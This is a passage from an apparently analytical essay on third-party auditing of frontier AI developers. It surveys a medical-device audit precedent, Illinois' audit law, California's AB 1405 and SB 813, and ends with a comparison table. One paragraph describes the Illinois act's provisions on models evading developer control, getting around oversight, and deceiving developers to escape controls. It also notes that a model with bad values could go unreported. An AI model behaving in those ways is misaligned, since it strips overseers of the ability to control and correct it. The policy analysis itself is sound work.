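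Clark and Hadfield also gave the more encouraging example of the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which a private auditor checks a manufacturer once against the quality-management standards of up to five countries. Officials watch some of the audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. It was too early to tell how well the scheme worked, but its growth shows that independent audits of a company's processes were practical on a large scale before 2020.

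### What auditors have to check in 2026

Some AI companies now publish specifications of how their language models should behave. These are closer to explicit norms than a reward function is, although they are written largely in ordinary prose and the companies rely on training to make the models follow them. An auditor can use such a specification as a reference standard by writing situations that a passage covers and counting how many of the model's answers comply. Like any scenario test, this covers only the situations tried, and it doesn't show whether the company chose the right rules.

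Recent state laws in the US also rely on documents. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of large frontier AI developers, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that Illinois modelled much of its act on California and New York laws that don't require annual audits of this kind.

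The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, applies safeguards and responds to incidents. Every year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the act, describe any material departures from it, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority they need.

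This is mostly management-based regulation, because the developer chooses its own thresholds and methods. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the act as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. That is a stricter test than the invented clause's check on a file. But the auditor still examines the developer's processes, and the audit provisions don't require evidence about what a model has learned to value.

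The act comes closest to addressing learned values in its provisions on loss of control. Its catastrophic risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The act defines all of these by what a model does, so a developer would have nothing to report about a model with bad values that never had an opportunity to act on them.

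A test of values could still enter the audit through the developer's framework. If a company promised in its framework to search each new model for hidden objectives, the auditor would have to check whether it had done so, because the act requires companies to comply with their frameworks. The company could later remove the promise if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so a future standard for learned values might enter the audit this way.

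The act addresses some of the access problems that IEEE's committee described. Auditors can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for their work, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, much as borrowers pay the rating agencies.

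California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026. The legislature's summary of one of them, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes rules for auditors but no test for a model's values. The state must set up a public register of auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They must be independent of the companies they audit and sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the summary of the final version mentions only jobs sought or accepted during the audit.

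The other law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. If California ever passed a requirement on learned values, the two laws would help supply qualified people to check it, but the state would still have to write the requirement and choose its reference standard.

| Instrument | What an auditor checks | Evidence about learned values |
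|---|---|---|
| Invented process clause | The developer's file, its tests and the robot's match with them | None beyond agreement with the owner's past choices |
| Explicit norms, as Arnold and colleagues proposed | The rules in the system and whether it follows them | Only for values that the rules express |
| A company's behaviour specification | Whether the model's answers comply with the document | Indirect, from conduct in the tested situations |
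| Illinois audit | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Not required, unless the framework includes it |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing about a model; it regulates who may audit and how | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Compliance with state law | Only if another state law requires it |
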